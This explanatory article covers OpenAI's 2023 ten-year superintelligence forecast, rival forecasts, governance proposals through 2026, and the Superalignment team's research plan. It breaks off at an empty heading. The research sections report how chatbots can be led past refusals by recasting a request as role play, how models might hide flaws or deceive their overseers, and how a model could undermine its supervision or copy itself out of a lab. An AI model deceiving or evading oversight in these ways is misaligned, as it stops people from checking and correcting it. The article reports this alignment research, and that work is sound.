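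### A rival laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton and the crowd

On 2 May 2023, twenty days before OpenAI's ten-year forecast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a prediction that was about as bold and no more precise. He told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that very capable, very general systems would come in the next few years. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away".

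Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind systems like ChatGPT, had just left Google. He told Hern (2023), in the Guardian interview *We've discovered the secret of immortality*, that the crunch would come in the next five to 20 years, though he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* gives the same five-to-20-year range for AI becoming smarter than humans altogether, so the early part of that range overlaps with OpenAI's forecast.

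Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. In mid-2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the site's dates as January 2026 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2031 for a stronger kind. A year earlier, the volunteers had expected the stronger kind in 2057. Grace and colleagues cite 2039 as the Metaculus figure for 2023, perhaps from earlier in the year, when the date was falling fast. Over the same year, the researchers in the survey moved their date for AI that could do every task from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI's leaders wrote when forecasts in general were moving earlier, probably because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

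| Forecast | Threshold | Date | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Exceeds experts in most domains and matches a very large company's output | 2033 | Conceivable by then |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | Human-level AI | By about 2033 | "Could" and "maybe" |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Smarter than humans | 2028 to 2043 | Expected range, with wide exceptions |
| Metaculus, mid-2023 | Stronger form of general AI | October 2031 | The crowd's combined forecast |
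| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 | Even odds |
| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, 2023 | 99% of remote jobs replaceable | 2027, 2036 and 2063 | Even odds for each person |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | Even odds |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | Even odds |

### Why the dates cannot be lined up

OpenAI's forecast can't be directly compared with the AI researchers' forecasts in this table, which are 14 and 83 years later, because the thresholds differ. A system could surpass experts in most domains but still fail at a few tasks, which could delay reaching the "every task" threshold for decades. Survey respondents were also told to consider only whether machines *could* do the work, whereas OpenAI's corporation threshold requires AI to actually do it.

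The comparison also depends on what OpenAI's leaders meant by "conceivable". If they meant a 10% chance by 2033, their forecast falls between the survey's 10% dates, which are 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation. If they privately thought it more likely than not, their forecast was much earlier than the survey's, but they never wrote that they thought so.

The Metaculus date seems to agree best with OpenAI's, but the question behind it was odd. To count as weakly general, a single system had to pass a Turing test (holding a conversation without the judges recognising a machine), a test of common-sense language and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version also required, among other things, passing a harder Turing test and assembling a car from instructions. In the comments on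 Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), David Mathers pointed out that benchmarks like these matter little in themselves. Forecasters presume that success on them goes along with the ability to automate work or science, which is what people care about.

### How the forecasts had moved by 2026

Hinton later narrowed his range. In a lecture covered by Analytics India Magazine, he gave AI a 50% chance of becoming smarter than people within 20 years, and Fortune reported that he has since said AGI could arrive in ten years or less. Erdil, the most cautious of the three in the 2023 discussion, halved his estimate, and in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) he put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

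Metaculus forecasts for two kinds of AI moved in opposite directions. In 2026, forecasters expected the stronger general AI in November 2030, almost a year earlier than they had in mid-2023, but they expected weakly general AI in September 2027, after once expecting it in January 2026. The later date may reflect the question's requirements more than the pace of AI, because one missing test is enough to delay the result. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a very wide range of about 8 months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, roughly the end of "this decade" if the phrase means the calendar decade.

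Expert panels remained far more cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), six years after OpenAI's deadline. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

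This doesn't show that experts had become more sceptical since 2023, because the panel consisted of different people answering a stricter question. The institute did repeat one question from 2025, about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reported the panel's first results, had already found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

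There is some reason to discount the panels' late dates. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast AI progress and other risks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by then (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Panellists in the 2026 survey also seem to have underestimated AI progress. They had to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, with the survey still open, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

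### Were the dates unsupported?

Within days of the May post, The Algorithmic Bridge's writer complained that OpenAI had no adequate grounds for its dates. The writer thought Altman and his co-founders were overconfident, given how little anyone knew about the future of AI. In February 2023 Altman had still treated superintelligence as a long-term matter, but by May he wanted governments to start preparing. The writer asked whether three months of progress, or six counting from ChatGPT's release, could justify such a change.

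The same essay turned one of Altman's own arguments against him. In 2015 he had mocked clever people who found superhuman machines ridiculous, and recalled that Einstein once saw no sign that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. The essay replied that if predictions about technology are that unreliable, confidence that superintelligence *will* come is just as open to doubt. The field could not even agree afterwards on whether its earlier forecasts had come true. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded an earlier survey of AI experts, found that deciding when AI had first achieved something was hard and subjective.

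In March 2023, a user called titotal predicted in the comments on Leong's post that there would be no AGI within ten years. Citing the slow progress of self-driving cars, titotal argued that deep learning would struggle wherever huge datasets were lacking or mistakes had serious consequences, and that AGI would need new ideas or far more computing power. Cotra suspected Kokotajlo of assuming that something must be only a few years away because he could see how it would be done, which she thought was a poor guide to what happens in practice.

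Critics also doubted that anyone could forecast AGI. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, wrote that Metaculus dates for it were no more reliable than chance. Vasco Grilo replied with the site's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community's forecasts a year before the answer was known scored 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But there were only 13 such questions, and Metaculus' own, separately calculated forecast scored a respectable 0.107.

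These objections defeat the two statements if they are read as confident predictions. They are much weaker against the claim that such AI was "conceivable" within ten years, because a critic who holds that nobody can forecast AI cannot rule that out either. To show that OpenAI was wrong to raise the possibility, a critic needed reasons why AI could not advance that fast. Titotal offered some, but The Algorithmic Bridge's writer, who also thought ten years was too soon for superintelligence, mostly did not.

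### Did OpenAI talk about superintelligence out of self-interest?

OpenAI stood to gain from being taken seriously as the maker of a world-changing technology. A dramatic date attracts attention, and the July announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs. Leike later said the team helped retain staff too. The more serious charge was that the forecast could help OpenAI win favourable rules. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that existing regulators could deal with current AI, so the possibility of superintelligence seemed to be the only reason for a new agency, which OpenAI might be able to influence.

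In October 2023 two computer scientists made a broader version of this charge, directed at warnings of catastrophe rather than at OpenAI's dates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to control the regulation of their own industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules.

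Altman wrote about the dangers of superhuman machines, and the need to regulate them, in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, which weakens the charge against him personally. The Algorithmic Bridge's writer, who disagreed with him about much else, concluded from this that he was sincere. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* suggested that the founders should know better than anyone how real the threat was, because they had developed the technology. That is fair for GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had used for months before the public saw it, but less convincing for a system that nobody had built. Erdil notes that people inside the industry usually expect much faster progress than outsiders do. They may know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job at an AI company.

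The better reply to the critics is that people with less to gain than OpenAI held similar views. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak about the dangers (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). He also wanted to escape the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation, he explained in The Spectator (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Few of them were campaigners, since only 7.6% had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

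This support has limits. Many AI researchers work in the industry or hope to, and two funders with a strong interest in AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. Its respondents were also divided over the warnings, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research.

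Even a proven motive would not make the forecast false. If OpenAI would have published the same sentence whatever its leaders believed, the sentence would not be evidence about AI either way. Readers should then keep the estimate they had before, perhaps the one in five that the researchers' survey implies, rather than lower it to zero.

The complaint about present harms applies even if the forecast is right. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on imaginary future dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the public with synthetic text and images. The Algorithmic Bridge's writer also doubted that superintelligence was the best answer to climate change or inequality. OpenAI's May post said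 that the risks of current AI needed attention too, but only in a single clause.

Researchers saw the two concerns as compatible. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening economic inequality, while 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But legislators have limited hearing time, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for deepfakes.

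## What was the forecast used to argue for, and what became of those proposals?

In OpenAI's May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used the ten-year forecast to argue that governments and companies should prepare rules before superintelligence exists. They wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology people had dealt with before, and that because it might threaten human survival, "we can't just be reactive". They gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as examples of technologies with the same property.

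The argument for starting early holds even if the forecast is unlikely to come true, provided the danger is grave and rules take years to build. Nuclear inspection took decades to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, began work in 1957. The treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections took effect in 1970, 25 years after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. An AI agency that took as long, starting in 2023, would be complete in 2048, fifteen years after the forecast decade ends. That is a good reason to start early, but it also raises doubt that such an agency would be ready in time.

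### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

The post called for the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing ones, which would end the race between them but concentrate enormous power in one organisation. Developers could instead agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year. The companies would stay separate, but somebody would have to measure how capable each one's models were. The post doesn't specify a rate or a unit for measuring capability.

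They also thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the measures such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then make them mandatory. The agency would focus on threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

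The voluntary stage began in July 2023, when OpenAI and six other companies made legally non-binding promises to the White House to test their models for safety before release, partly with outside experts.

The comparison with the IAEA has two weak points. First, the nuclear treaty makes inspections compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept them by choice, whereas an AI agency would above all have to inspect the leaders in AI. Second, nuclear inspectors know what to measure, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worried that people were talking about auditing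 and verifying AI systems before the science could support it.

Companies and open-source projects would be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI's leaders thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, so GPT-4 was presumably exempt. The proposal would therefore have had very little effect on OpenAI's business at the time.

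### Why not simply stop?

OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence. It expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, and it thought that preventing it would be risky and difficult. The company argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost was falling, more developers were joining in, and superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". It said that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

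But much of this also counts against their own inspection agency. In the same post they wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the agency workable. If inspectors can find every project above the threshold and deal with those that refuse inspection, they can also enforce a halt. The agreed limit on yearly growth would be a halt if developers set the rate at zero.

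Falling compute requirements are a problem for both schemes. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer could reach the same level after five years with 1/243 of the compute (3⁵ = 243). Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold to cover smaller projects.

A ban is still harder to enforce than inspection, because it takes away all the benefit and so gives developers more reason to hide their work. It would also have to last indefinitely. The argument is therefore fairly strong against a permanent worldwide ban, but much weaker against a pause or a slowdown.

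The appeal to a technological path is the least convincing part of the post's argument, since OpenAI was one of the companies choosing that path. In *Chapter 8* of an online book about keeping control of AI, Aguirre (2025) argued that AGI is not inevitable and proposed a way to prevent it. Even if others would build superintelligence anyway, OpenAI would have a reason to join them only if its involvement made the result safer. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever may well have believed it would, but they didn't argue for that in the post.

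### OpenAI's record in Europe and California

Two days after the post appeared, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022. The company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category with strict legal duties.

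This is consistent with the May post, even though it looks hypocritical. In that post, OpenAI's leaders had asked for strict rules only for much more powerful systems. The final act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have taken about twice that. Europe thus adopted a compute threshold, as OpenAI's leaders had suggested, but set it low enough to cover a model they had apparently wanted to exempt. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models.

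OpenAI's opposition to a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, is harder to defend. The bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute estimated for GPT-4. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, much as OpenAI's May 2023 post had proposed for systems above its threshold. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

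OpenAI's letter did not flatly contradict its May post, which had asked for rules from national governments and an international agency. Fifty different state laws would also be a real burden. But Congress had no comparable law ready, and if rules must come before the systems they govern, a company has some reason to prefer an early, flawed law to none.

By then Altman was also describing AI as a contest between countries. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that the world faced a strategic choice about who would control AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). An agency that inspects everyone needs cooperation from the governments that Altman wanted "democratic AI" to defeat.

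### The three endgames

Altman returned to the theme in September 2026, when he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Later that month, he called for global standards at the UN Security Council and said that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

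In October he described to employees three ways in which the race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The account comes from two people who knew about the meeting, and OpenAI has not published Altman's remarks. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains the options in detail:

- An international agency like the IAEA would enforce safety standards. Altman preferred this.
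- The main AI companies would merge, or do their most advanced work through a shared institution like the European physics laboratory CERN, which would supply models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis.
- One company would be first to build AI that keeps improving itself, and would use the resulting wealth and power to cut off its rivals' supply of computing. Altman called this the "Eliezer" plan, after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thought it very bad.

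The agency and the shared institution closely resemble proposals that OpenAI's leaders had made in May 2023. The single dominant company was new, and The News International put it in the headline of *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). The label is unfair to Yudkowsky. As Huxiu's article points out, in 2022 he mentioned burning all the GPUs (the chips that run AI) to illustrate how drastic an action would have to be, and explained that he was not recommending it.

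Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which option to promote, and that it could not risk falling behind its competitors while others tried to reach an agreement. Every leading company can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will slow down, even if all of them would like to. An enforceable rule could solve this problem because no company would fall behind by obeying it.

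### Limits "relative to people"

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the test for the first threshold should be whether developers can still reliably track what a model is doing.

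This was a change from 2023, when OpenAI's leaders treated safety as an open research problem and gave the difficulty of stopping the development of superintelligence as a reason to go ahead. Altman and Brockman now wrote that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of it, and thought every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

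Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is too harsh on the principle, because having to prove that its safeguards are good enough could hold a developer back for years. But the criticism is fair if each company judges that for itself, and nothing in the proposal prevents this.

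### Can perplexity measure how capable AI is?

The agreed limit on yearly growth had lacked a unit in 2023. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published eight days before Altman and Brockman's, proposed one. Perplexity is another way of writing the prediction error in the scaling laws. If the error is L bits per word, the perplexity is

2^L

An error of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, and an error of 2 bits gives 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every model.

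Pachocki bases his case on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In his view, most other techniques harness the intelligence it produces. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for improvements in methods, which let developers train stronger models with the same compute.

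Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason through long problems. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the graph is right, a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

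Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress such a limit would allow. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and related their scores on a general capability index to their perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best downloadable models rose by 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models, and under a real limit those companies would probably put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

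They could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur, but it could still be as capable as its developer wanted.

Choosing the number would be hard even if everyone measured honestly. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The 2023 forecast had the same problem. Altman and Brockman's test of whether people can still monitor the model avoids some of this problem, but someone has to judge the result.

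### What is missing from the 2026 proposal

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Yearly growth in capability, as one option | Capability relative to people |
| Condition for going further | Inspections, audits and safety tests above a threshold | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| Measure | Capability or compute, with no unit for capability | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
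| Number | None | None |
| Enforcer | An international authority | None |
| Role of governments | Could run a joint project and impose the rules | None given |
| Timetable | None, though companies would act before countries | None |
| Stopping | Risky and difficult | Better than losing control |

The later text has a better measure but no longer names anyone to enforce the limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The omission is odd because Altman had reportedly told staff in October that he preferred an international agency. It also weakens the proposal at its most important point, since Altman and Brockman themselves argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

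In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI companies' decisions, McKee (2026) proposed that a commitment is checkable only if it includes a named person, a date, a number and a way of stopping that someone has used or tested. Neither OpenAI text meets this standard. The company has used a way of stopping, when it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, but it has not promised to pause again at any particular point.

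Anthropic was more specific on the same day, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These steps are modest, but outsiders can at least ask whether Anthropic has kept to them. Amodei also published proposals for legislation. An earlier Anthropic draft, described in Huxiu's article, would let the US Commerce Department intervene in a model's training or use if the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 people.

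OpenAI plans to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an American industry body, with Google and Anthropic around the end of 2026. It is the closest thing to an enforcer that OpenAI is helping to build. Independent assessors would work inside the companies, but as of October the founders still disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others.

Leaving governments out also creates a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back their products. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) notes that private organisations already set standards in advance for products from building materials to electronics. An agreement on safety tests could follow those examples, but an agreement to limit how good a product can be is much closer to what the law forbids.

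## How did OpenAI plan to align superintelligence in four years?

OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the alignment research. The Superalignment team would first align an AI system about as good at this research as a person, then run it on a huge scale and use the results to align stronger systems. On Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP, Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy" because it relied on AI to solve a problem that people were creating by building AI, but he thought it was the best plan they had.

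### Why human feedback would stop working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only as long as people can judge a model's answers. OpenAI gave the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

Leike described a subtler problem to Wiblin. Developers want a model to avoid mistakes, but human feedback only teaches it to avoid mistakes that people would find. If reviewers can spot nine out of ten kinds of bug, a model that writes no bugs gets the same score as one that writes only the tenth kind, so training doesn't favor the bug-free model.

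Feedback can also push a model away from the truth. If a reviewer believes something false, the feedback rewards the model for repeating it. If the model gives correct information that the reviewer lacks, such as an obscure fact about biology, the reviewer may mark the answer down. Leike thought there were probably very few subjects on which a model and its reviewer had exactly the same information, and found it "kind of crazy" that the method worked as well as it did.

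Training on human feedback worked well on the models of the time. In an early test, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger but lacked this training. The team predicted that the method would fail on much stronger models. In a footnote to its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI added that other assumptions might fail too, such as the assumption that models can't detect and undermine their own supervision.

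### The automated alignment researcher

Leike told Wiblin that models able to do machine-learning research were coming whether or not OpenAI built them. The team planned to make such a model trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment work, rather than build an AI researcher from scratch.

Leike expected the model to take over the work task by task. Some tasks were ordinary engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results, and the whole industry was already trying to automate those. The team wanted to concentrate on the tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would most improve human oversight. Leike aimed to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the work.

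The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike told Filan that it would probably not exceed a hundred within the four years. The added labor would come from running more copies of the AI, perhaps the equivalent of millions of employees. Running these copies was the main reason for the compute pledge. Leike wanted to "turn compute into alignment", so that the company could make faster progress on safety by using more chips.

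Leike thought human-level AI would be far easier to align than superintelligence. In his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he had described the "more modest goal" of aligning a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. He told Wiblin that people alive today might never be able to align a vastly smarter system directly. But they might align the next model, which could then help them align the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence.

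The first AI researcher also would not have to be the best model OpenAI could make. A company that sells a chatbot loses customers if making it safer also makes it much less capable. An AI researcher used internally would not have to compete for customers, so the team could accept a safer training method that somewhat reduced its ability.

The weak point is the chain of models. If each model had a 95% chance of passing good alignment on to the next, and the chances were independent, ten steps would all succeed only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). Leike answered that people would check and publish the results at every step, with better tools each time, so later steps might be safer than earlier ones. That is possible, but later models would also be harder to check.

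### Five lines of research

In its announcement, OpenAI listed five lines of research, some to train the AI researcher and others to check the result. Leike wanted to keep the training separate from the checks because a model trained on a safety test may pass it without being safe.

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI. A person reading a long program will probably miss a bug. If a second model points to the faulty line and explains the problem, the person only has to check that claim. Leike told Wiblin about a 2022 experiment in which people looking for flaws in summaries found 50% more when they saw critiques written by a GPT-3.5 model. The team hoped to build on this in stages, with people and their AI assistants training better assistants for harder tasks. It also wanted to try rival methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and measure which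 worked best.

The team had a way to test whether an assistant was failing to report problems it could detect. Developers plant flaws in some programs, train one copy of a model to pick out the flawed ones, and ask another copy to describe any flaws it finds. If the first copy picks out 90 of 100 flawed programs but the second mentions the flaw in only 60, the model has failed to report at least 30 flaws it can detect. Leike called the difference between the two copies' results the discriminator-critique gap, and thought a large gap would be very worrying.

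Filan said the whole approach had a problem because an assistant might learn to write critiques that merely sound convincing, and people who rely on it would then reward even more convincing ones. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things the team had to work out. He proposed training a deceptive model on purpose to see whether the oversight would catch it.

Generalization concerns how a model behaves in cases that nobody checks. Developers can reward a model for answering "What is 2 + 2?" truthfully, but they need it to be equally truthful about a biology question they can't answer themselves. The evidence from existing models was mixed. OpenAI had trained a model to follow instructions, almost entirely in English, and it also followed instructions in German, though it sometimes replied in English. But ChatGPT would refuse to help with a crime, then might agree if the user presented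 the request as role play. Leike said nobody knew why following instructions had carried over to German while refusing to help with crimes had not carried over to role play.

OpenAI wanted to test robustness by automating the search for bad behaviour. A program could reword a forbidden request in thousands of ways, for example as a scene in a play, and record which versions the model answers.

Automated interpretability uses AI to examine the inside of a model. Earlier in 2023 OpenAI had published a first attempt, in which GPT-4 tried to explain each of the roughly 300,000 neurons, or small computing units, in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 received some text and a record of how strongly one neuron had responded to each word, and wrote an explanation, for example that the neuron responds to mentions of Canada. It then used only this explanation to predict how the neuron would respond to new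 text. OpenAI scored each explanation by how closely the prediction matched the neuron's actual response.

Most of the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Leike thought alignment might be solvable without interpretability, and did not see how interpretability could solve it alone. He valued interpretability mainly as a check. If the tools found signs of deception in a model, that would be a reason not to use the model. Training it until the signs disappeared would be a mistake, because that would probably just make the tools useless.

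The last line of research was adversarial testing, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its other methods caught them. The models would attempt harmless deceptions, which might include getting a person to say a certain phrase or run a command that does nothing, without anyone noticing. Leike compared this to testing a building's security by hiring someone who only has to get inside and shake your hand. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the laboratory, because it might succeed.

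### The milestones, and what would count as solved

When Filan asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked backwards from the mid-2027 deadline. By mid-2025, the team wanted to know which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, the team would have mostly finished building the researcher, if a capable enough model existed by then. It would then have about a year to align superintelligence.

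The schedule allowed about two years for people to find methods for aligning a human-level system, then one year for the AI to solve what OpenAI considered a much harder problem. This makes sense only if the automated researchers are extremely productive. Leike described systems that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years of work a week would equal the output of about 52,000 people, and the team had 20.

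OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that, for the problem to count as solved, the team would also have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments. Leike told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. He also wanted independent auditors, since his own team was part of the company it would have to judge.

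But footnote C doesn't specify which researchers count or how many must agree. Leike said experts disagreed about how hard alignment is and which research was most promising. They might never agree that a solution works, even if it does. They could also agree and be wrong, especially about a system designed or trained to look safe. The standard would be easier to apply if OpenAI had named the tests a solution had to pass.

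In the same footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the team might not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, and hoped the findings would still help others plan. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its goal, it would have to admit this publicly. He told Wiblin that if models had become very powerful by then, the leading companies would have to get together and might need to slow down.

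Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance of success at 15%. As Leike pointed out, that was the chance of OpenAI succeeding within four years, so both numbers can be reasonable.

### Can a weak model train a strong one?

In the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns and eleven colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, asked what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Nobody could test this with people supervising a superintelligence, so they had a small model supervise a large one.

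The experiment has three steps. Researchers train the small model on correct answers to a task, then use it to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They train the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it can do with perfect supervision. The student might copy the small model's mistakes. But it has already learned a lot from training on text, so the labels might be enough to show it which task to do, and it could then outperform the small model.

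OpenAI measured the result as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling despite being trained on imperfect labels.

One of the paper's smaller experiments shows how the formula works. AlexNet, an old image-recognition model, got 56.6% of images right. A much stronger model got 74.9% right when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, the stronger model beat AlexNet by 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so the PGR is 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

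A less accurate model can have a higher PGR. With a weaker student, the same experiment gave a PGR of 58%, but this student got only 60.7% of the images right. Its PGR was higher because its ceiling was just 63.7%, which left a smaller gap to recover.

### What the team found

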